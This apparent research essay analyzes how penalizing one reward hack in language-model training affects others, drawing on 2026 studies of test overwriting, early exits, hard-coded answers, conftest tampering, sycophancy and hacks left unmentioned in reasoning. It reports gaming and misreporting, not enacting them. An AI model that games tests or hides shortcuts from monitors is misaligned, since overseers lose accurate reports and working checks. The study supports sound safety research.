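To look for a general feature, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. The sentences in each pair were as alike as possible, except that one involved an illegitimate shortcut. Wu and Tang averaged the differences between the model's hidden states for the two sentences to get a "shortcut" direction. They then projected the hidden states of each coding response onto this direction and checked how well the score separated hacks from other responses.

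AUC measures the separation as the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen response of the other kind, so 0.5 is chance level. The shortcut direction reached 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached 0.51 to 0.57. The shortcut directions before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, so training barely changed the direction.

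A direction derived from sentences about other subjects also identifies rewritten tests, so the models represent something the two have in common. A penalty on one loophole could carry over to another through a shared feature like this. If early exits also scored high on this direction, a penalty on overwriting tests might weaken the feature and suppress both hacks.

Wu and Tang's countermeasure does not test for this carryover. They lowered the reward of responses with above-average shortcut scores, which suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the hidden states during generation. This penalty would have applied directly to any early exit with a high score. A test of carryover would penalize overwriting with a detector that ignores early exits, and use the shortcut score only to predict how the penalty affects early exits.

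### From editing the tests to hard-coding answers

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares two hacks that differ much more. In its training task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model returns one file containing the problem and its answer, and another containing the test. It can cheat by changing the numbers or the target, or by making the test always return True. The researchers can check the arithmetic against the original problem, so they know exactly which responses cheat.

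Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After further training with GRPO, Qwen cheated on 96.3% of the problems, almost always by replacing the test.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. They showed it up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Here the model cheated differently, by fitting its code to the visible tests. For example, one problem asked for the largest number that divides $n$ and is smaller than $n$. The visible tests used 3 and 7, which are prime, so the model wrote a function that always returns 1.

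On HumanEval, the share of hard-coded solutions rose from 0.03 before any training to 0.38 after it. When Khalifa and colleagues repeated the GRPO stage with increasing penalties for cheating at the arithmetic game, the share fell to 0.15 on HumanEval and from 0.14 to 0.03 on LeetCode problems, even though the penalties applied only to the game. Of the experiments here, this one is closest to the case of overwriting and exiting early.

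### Less suppression or less reinforcement

The drop could also mean that the penalty kept hard-coding from becoming common. Khalifa and colleagues gave an honest solution a reward of 1, a failed one 0, and a cheating one $1 - p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Whether this penalty makes cheating less likely depends on the other solutions in the group. One example is a group with three honest solutions, three cheating ones and two failures, ignoring the small reward for correct formatting.

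| Penalty $p$ | Reward for cheating | Advantage of a cheating response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.52 |

In this group, the smallest penalty only weakens the reinforcement of cheating, while the two larger ones reverse it. If a group contains only cheating responses and failures, cheating has a positive advantage at all three penalty sizes.

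Training on the game without a penalty had made hard-coding more common on HumanEval, so weaker reinforcement in the game would produce less hard-coding even if no negative gradient spread to it. The final rate of 15% supports this reading, since it is still five times the rate before training. The experiment shows that a penalty limited the spread of hacking, but not that it reduced a habit the model already had. One could test for such a reduction by starting with the model that hard-codes 38% of the time, penalizing only its cheating in the arithmetic game, and checking whether its hard-coding rate on HumanEval drops.

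When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the model hardly cheated during GRPO, even without a penalty. If it also rarely hard-coded answers on HumanEval, the absence of reinforcement would be enough to explain most of the drop.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a case in which hacking became rarer across settings without any penalty on hacks. A model trained with a "Programmer" prefix in its prompt learned to exploit a grader. It then hacked 49.8% of the time with that prefix and 53.6% of the time with one that forbade hacking. Regularizing the model toward its default persona during training suppressed hacking with every prefix tested, including the one used in training. The paper suggests that a model that hacks less often in general gives reinforcement learning fewer hacks to reward. A penalty could work the same way, by making early hacks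 so rare that training never amplifies them.

### How the benchmark rates could mislead

Khalifa and colleagues calculated the rate of hard-coding only among solutions that passed the visible tests. If the penalized model solved more problems honestly, the rate would fall even if the number of hard-coded solutions stayed the same. Such an increase is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the number of honest passing solutions would have to grow about 3.5 times on HumanEval and more than 5 times on LeetCode.

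The labels are also imperfect. A language model classified which solutions were hard-coded, and its labels matched human annotations for 86% of the GRPO-trained model's HumanEval solutions and 90% of its LeetCode solutions. The exact size of the LeetCode drop, which is only 11 percentage points, is therefore somewhat uncertain.

The HumanEval prompt also resembled the earlier one. Each contained a solution file and a test file, instructions to return edited versions of both files, and a statement that the model would be rewarded only if the test passed. This shared wording probably made the hidden states similar, so suppression might spread less to a prompt that doesn't mention tests or rewards.

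Khalifa and colleagues suggest that models generalize a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a particular technique. This resembles the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, and a penalty that weakened such a disposition would suppress the use of many loopholes at once. But they measured only behavior, not the model's hidden states or gradients, so we can't tell whether editing a test and hard-coding its answers became rarer because the model represents the two similarly.

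### A detector that transfers between kinds of hacking

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did use internal vectors, but they took them from a reward model, a network that scores responses, rather than from the model they were training to behave well. They kept the reward model fixed while one language model learned to write responses that earned high scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws, and a detector learned to recognize these responses from the reward model's internal vectors.

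The researchers then trained a new policy and multiplied each reward by $A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the detector's estimate of how likely the response is to be genuine and $\gamma$ is usually 2 or 3. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward, and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%.

They studied three kinds of hacking. In sycophancy, the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. In length bias, it writes longer responses because the reward model scores them higher. In code gaming, it exploits visible tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The table shows how detectors trained on one kind affected all three.

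| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Response length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |

The sycophancy detector shortened responses almost as much as the length detector did, but it reduced code gaming less than a third as much as the specialized detector did. Detectors also transferred better between sycophancy and length bias, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, than when code gaming was involved, where the AUC was 0.55 to 0.62.

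Beigi and colleagues relate this to the reward model's internal vectors, where code gaming forms a distinct cluster. The two broadly match, but this isn't an independent test of similarity, because the detector uses the same vectors and so will transfer better to hacks that lie close to its training examples.

Cluster distance also doesn't explain why the effect was asymmetric. The distance between two clusters is the same in both directions, but the code-gaming detector reduced sycophancy and length each by more than half as much as the detector specialized for that behavior, while neither of the other detectors reduced code gaming by even a third as much as the code-gaming detector did. This asymmetry could arise if some kinds of hacking respond more easily to a lower reward than others.

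More importantly, the sycophancy detector directly lowered the rewards of code responses, so code gaming was itself penalized in this experiment. The result shows that a detector can detect hacks it never saw in training, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that a penalty on sycophancy spreads to code gaming through the policy's parameters.

### How a weak detector can still reduce hacking

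On code gaming, the sycophancy detector had an AUC of 0.58, not much better than chance. Code gaming still fell from 61.3% to 48.2%, which may be partly because the detector lowered rewards for genuine and exploitative responses alike. The training objective also penalizes departures from the starting model, which gamed the code task only 4.2% of the time. If rewards shrink while this penalty stays the same, the policy remains closer to the starting model and games the task less.

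A rough calculation shows how little shrinkage this takes. Suppose that every gaming response earns $d$ more than every other response, and that training reaches the optimum of the objective. If a gate multiplies all rewards by $c$, the gaming rate $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0} \, e^{c \, d / \beta}$$

where $q_0$ is the starting rate and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With $q_0 = 4.2\%$, a rate of 61.3% without a gate means that $d/\beta$ is about 3.59. To bring the rate down to 48.2%, $c$ has to be about 0.85. A gate that cut every reward by 15%, without distinguishing hacks from honest work at all, would have the same effect as the sycophancy detector.

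This doesn't show that the detector worked that way, since real responses earn many different rewards and training may end before reaching the optimum. A control run with a random gate of the same average strength would show how much of the reduction came from recognizing hacks.

### When the clusters predict the wrong spread

Beigi and colleagues provide more direct evidence of how learning one exploit affects a model's use of others. They trained a language model to find exploits. When they trained it only on code gaming, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although sycophancy earned no reward. Training it only on length bias raised the rate to just 41.8%.

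The detectors' results would suggest the opposite order, because in the reward model's vectors, length bias is much closer to sycophancy than code gaming is. But the tangent kernel is the same for rewards and penalties, so a penalty on code gaming might still suppress sycophancy more than a penalty on length bias would. To predict this, a developer would need the policy's hidden states or gradients, and Beigi and colleagues took their measurements from the reward model.

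## Why an unpenalized loophole can gain over a training run

A penalty on overwriting can make early exits rarer at first but more common by the end of training. In most experiments that penalized one form of hacking, another form also became rarer, but in those experiments the alternative had rarely become common while still earning full reward. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples. As overwrites disappear from those samples, the penalty's side effect on exits disappears too, while every exit that the grader misses still earns reward.

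### The expected update

Suppose the model samples option $b$ with probability $\pi_b$ and receives reward $r_b$. A step on that sample pushes the logits by $r_b (e_b - \pi)$, where $e_b$ again has a 1 for option $b$ and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over everything the model might sample gives a push on option $a$ of $\pi_a (r_a - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The tangent kernel $K$ then spreads these pushes between options. For a step of unit size, the expected change in the logits is

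$$\Delta z = K \cdot \big[\pi_a (r_a - \bar r)\big]$$

and subtracting the probability-weighted average of $\Delta z$ gives the changes in log-probability, as before.

A long run differs from a single penalty because of the factor $\pi_a$, the probability that the model samples the option. If each response has a 40% chance of being an overwrite, about 98% of groups of eight responses contain at least one, compared with only 15% if the chance is 2%.

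In this example, which uses invented numbers, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, an overwrite earns −1, and an undetected exit earns +1. The 0.3 could mean that 30% of honest attempts pass the tests. The kernel value is 1 between each option and itself, 0.5 between the two loopholes, and 0 between either loophole and honest solving. The table compares the calculated change in the exit's log-probability at two sets of probabilities, listed in the order honest, overwrite, exit.

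| Contribution to the exit's change | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.88, 0.02, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | +0.1150 | +0.0656 |
| Penalty on overwriting, through the kernel | −0.1700 | −0.0134 |
| Softmax correction | +0.0060 | +0.0287 |
| Total | −0.0490 | +0.0809 |

The exit is equally likely in both columns and equally similar to overwriting. While overwriting is common, the penalty's indirect push outweighs the exit's own reward, and the exit's log-probability falls by 0.049. Once overwriting is rare, the indirect push is less than a tenth as strong, and the exit's log-probability rises by 0.081. Part of that gain comes through the softmax, because the average reward has risen to 0.344, so an ordinary honest attempt is now below average and its logit falls.

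### Eighty updates

Repeating this update from the first set of probabilities, with the kernel held fixed, gives the following course.

| Updates | Honest | Overwrite | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| 40 | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 60 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| 70 | 55% | 4% | 41% |
| 80 | 10% | 3% | 87% |

The exit's probability falls to a low of 3.9% after 23 updates and doesn't return to its starting value until about update 58. A developer who stopped training at update 40 would see two suppressed loopholes and a model that solves the task honestly 93% of the time. By about update 78, the exit dominates, because the push toward it grows with its probability.

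Overwriting also recovers from 2% to 4%, although every overwrite still earns −1. Reinforcing exits raises the logit of overwriting through the same kernel by which penalizing overwriting earlier lowered the logit of exiting.

A larger overlap between the loopholes delays this course but does not prevent it. The next table repeats the two calculations with different overlaps.

| Overlap between the loopholes | Exit's change at 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | Exit's change at 0.88, 0.02, 0.1 |
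|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.127 | +0.094 |
| 0.5 | −0.049 | +0.081 |
| 1 | −0.225 | +0.068 |

Similarity determines the sign of the change in the first column but has little effect in the second. With an overlap of 1, every update moves the logits of the two loopholes by the same amount, so the change depends on their average reward, weighted by how often each occurs. In the second column, exits are five times as common as overwrites, and the average is 0.67, more than twice the reward for honest work.

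The outcome depends much more on the honest reward. If honest attempts earned 1, the same as exits, the exit's log-probability would fall by 0.168 in the first case and 0.044 in the second. Suppression would slow as overwriting disappeared, but it would not reverse, because exits would have no advantage over honest work. One-step suppression may therefore last on exercises the model can already solve.

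It may also last if the exit starts out rare. With the exit at 0.1%, overwriting at 2% and honest solving at 97.9%, the original rewards still lower the exit's log-probability by 0.036 per update. Even after the turning point, an option this rare gains very slowly, and the run may end before the gain matters.

Similar equations appear in recent work on how behaviors spread during reinforcement learning. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives dynamics that resemble the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, in which whatever does better than average becomes more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, also from evolutionary theory, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the trait's covariance with success. Its first test trained a small artificial policy with GRPO and varied a trait's initial frequency and its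 correlation with the rewarded quality. Traits that correlated positively with reward spread, traits that correlated negatively declined, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that appeared in no response could not spread, however much reward it would have earned.

So a penalty could protect against the exit by making it so rare early in training that the model never samples it. Whether a given penalty does this has to be measured. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. For the early exit, this would mean measuring the effect of the penalty separately from the effect of the exit's own reward, and finding when the reward's effect becomes larger.

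### Closed, failing and penalized loopholes

A loophole can stop earning reward for several reasons, which affect training differently. The developer may close it, for example by protecting the test function so that overwriting it has no effect, and the attempt then gets the same reward as any other wrong answer. The model may exploit an open loophole badly, in which case a better attempt would succeed. Or the grader may detect the attempt and give it a lower reward than an honest failure.

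We can compare the advantages under GRPO using a group of eight responses that includes two overwriting attempts. An honest solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

| What happens to an overwriting attempt | Advantage with two honest solutions in the group | Advantage with none |
|---|---|---|
| The loophole is closed (reward 0) | −0.58 | 0 |
| The attempt fails (reward 0) | −0.58 | 0 |
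| The grader penalizes it (reward −1) | −1.41 | −1.73 |

On problems the model can't solve, a penalty discourages exploiting the loophole only if it brings the reward below that of a wrong answer. Wong and colleagues' penalty didn't lower the reward that far, so it affected the advantages exactly as closing the loophole would have.

Closing one loophole can favor another from the first update, even when penalizing it would have suppressed both for a while. If an overwrite earned 0 instead of −1 in the earlier calculation, the exit's log-probability would rise by 0.035 at the first set of probabilities instead of falling by 0.049.

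### Rerouting to the exploit that still pays

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested what a model does when developers close some of its loopholes during training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests it passed in an incomplete set. The model could cheat by returning an object that compares equal to anything, by ending the program with `sys.exit`, or by tampering with `conftest.py`, which configures the test program. A separate, complete set of tests showed which solutions were correct.

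Hacking became frequent after about 164 steps. At about step 180, when about 40% of responses were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different graders. Three of the graders closed two exploits and left the third open. The researchers did not tell the model about the change.

| Exploit left open | Rate of that exploit after 60 more steps |
|---|---|
| Object that equals anything | 61% |
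| `conftest.py` | 54% |
| `sys.exit` | 49% |

In each copy, the open exploit accounted for 85 to 91% of all hacks. Under the original grader, with all three exploits open, the hacking rate levelled off near 65%. Closing two exploits therefore reduced hacking only slightly and mainly shifted it to the one left open.

The model used the unpenalized exploit more as the others stopped earning reward, even though it evidently represented the exploits partly in a common way. Beigi and colleagues derived directions in the model's activations for three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the grader will accept it, and working out how to exploit the difference. When they left one family of exploits out of the derivation and tested on it, the direction for exploit reasoning still separated high from low scores with an AUC of 0.81.

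That fits the multi-step calculation, including its condition about honest reward. The share of solutions that passed the complete tests never rose above 49% in the original run, while a working exploit passes the incomplete tests nearly every time. But the experiment closed loopholes rather than penalizing them, so it doesn't show how long a penalty on two exploits would have held back the third.

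### Hacking that returned after correct rewards

Another copy of the model was rewarded based on the complete tests, so exploits no longer earned a reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the original grader. Hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps when the model first learned it.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the quick return of hacking to an ability that the model kept while it was trained with correct rewards. They asked the model about a fixed set of hacks and had language models judge its answers. The share of hacks on which it showed all three abilities stayed at about 73% during the 80 steps in which it almost stopped hacking. Removing the corresponding directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing control directions did, and barely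 changed accuracy on programming problems. It also made the model worse at passing the incomplete tests in partly honest ways, so the directions are not specific to cheating.

At least part of the speed has a simpler explanation. Training pushes on an option in proportion to its probability, so a model that still hacks 3% of the time has far more hacking to reinforce than one that has not yet found the exploits. Another copy, trained on random rewards, could help separate this explanation from retained ability. Its score on the questions fell to about 15%, while 4 to 7% of its responses still looked like hacks. If hacking returned more slowly in that copy than in the one trained on correct rewards, despite the higher starting rate, retained ability would be the better explanation.

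Either way, a low rate of hacking at the end of a penalized period of training is weak evidence of how the model will respond to the next grader with a loophole. The developer in the running example would therefore take a risk by removing the check for overwriting once overwriting has disappeared.

### The three-phase rebound

In Wu and Tang's experiment, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could rewrite their own tests. Both models abandoned a loophole and then returned to it, although the grader did not change. This happened in all five random seeds for each model.

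In roughly the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many responses, but their own solutions could not pass the new checks, so these attempts earned no more reward than wrong answers. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, and they seldom succeeded on medium and hard exercises. They then returned to rewriting the tests, now using print statements that could not fail, and this behavior soon dominated training.

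The early rewrites failed, but no grader penalized them, and a small change in how the model wrote them was enough to earn them reward. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned indirectly from the honest phase what kind of output passes. The expected-update formula is also consistent with a simpler explanation, in which a few rewrites with print statements occurred by chance, received the full reward, and became more common. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

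Wu and Tang's paper does give good evidence about the role of honest reward. They first replaced the hard exercises with easy ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to it. Easier exercises might change more than the amount of reward, so the researchers also kept the easy exercises and limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10. In both models, a lower limit made the honest phase shorter and the rebound earlier.

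This matches the comparison between honest rewards of 0.3 and 1, where only the lower reward let the exit take over. It also suggests that a developer could counter the loophole without a penalty, by starting with exercises the model can usually solve and adding harder ones later. Honest work would then earn about as much as an undetected hack from the start. The results for Llama show that this is not always enough.

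### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

A penalty can also split one behavior into a version that is visible to the grader and one that isn't. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to check whether a model is cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026), Google describes an example of this split from a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning.

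Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

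If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as their indicators, unmentioned hacks became roughly four times as common, and mentioned ones declined by only about 10%. That decline is much smaller than the 61% drop in vocabulary, so the model must also have used fewer or less obvious words for many of the hacks it still mentioned.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed such talk, but it isn't evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, because shortcuts that kept earning reward could have become more common without it.

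The silent shortcut is about as similar to the penalized behavior as an alternative can be. The solution may be identical, with only the reasoning before it different. This similarity does little to suppress the silent shortcut, because the solution appears in both penalized and rewarded responses and the updates on its tokens partly cancel. The remaining update falls mostly on the words the grader uses to tell the two apart, so training makes the model much less likely to mention the shortcut but only slightly less likely to take it.

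Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. In the coding example, this means a detector that reads the reasoning could make early exits harder to find without making them rarer.

### Penalties that follow the model

Because suppression of an alternative may wear off, a developer can keep looking for new patterns and penalize them as they appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a method called Dynalize. The method was used with a reward model trained on human preferences in clinical counseling and creative writing, where no program can check the result.

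Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, along with their scores and whether training is currently reinforcing them. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favor and may propose one new penalty, but only if the pattern appears in responses to at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward model's score by 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the responses in a step triggers it.

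Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each task and judged the results with external benchmarks. The table gives the average benchmark score over the last 50 steps and the best score during training.

| Training | Counseling, end | Counseling, best | Writing, end | Writing, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.39 | 3.69 | 56.0 | 58.9 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.84 | 3.92 | 60.8 | 62.1 |

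The reward model gave higher scores to the policies trained without penalties, as would be expected if they had learned to exploit it. Over 90% of the unpenalized policies' counseling replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns that Dynalize had found in that task, and the average reply showed more than four. With the penalties, the average was below two. In creative writing, almost every story by the unpenalized policy contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

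Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it rose in the same way until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered this opening. Penalties on other patterns didn't visibly slow the rise. This doesn't contradict the similarity account, since an opening word may have little in common with those other patterns inside the model, but it shows why a few early penalties can't replace continued monitoring.

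After a penalty took effect, rarer patterns vanished within a few steps, and their penalties were removed from the list. The most common patterns persisted at low rates until the end of training. The expected-update formula would predict this persistence, since the push against a pattern weakens as the pattern becomes rarer.

The method can penalize a loophole only if it appears in the sampled responses. If a loophole occurs in 1% of responses, the chance that it appears for at least two of the 16 prompts in a check is about 4%. At 5% of responses, the chance is about 47%. These figures assume that responses are independent and that the language model always identifies the pattern. A new loophole would therefore often grow to several percent of responses before the method penalized it. If the language model did not identify it as a loophole, it could keep growing.

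Removing penalties is also risky. A pattern that still has a probability of 0.1% has about a 60% chance of not appearing among the 512 responses in a step, and that absence is enough to end its penalty. Hacking in the 14-billion-parameter coding model rose from 3% back to 25% in 22 steps once it was rewarded again. Dynalize would have several chances to detect such a return, but a developer could also keep old penalties on the list, which would make the list longer to check.

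In the earlier example, suppose the developer discovers the early exit at update 60, when the probabilities are about 86%, 2% and 12%, and gives it a reward of −1 as well. The next update lowers the log-probability of exiting by 0.26 and that of overwriting by 0.20. Most of the drop for overwriting comes from the new penalty, because the model now overwrites too rarely for the old penalty to have much effect. The overlap between the two loopholes helps the developer again until the model finds a third way to earn the reward.
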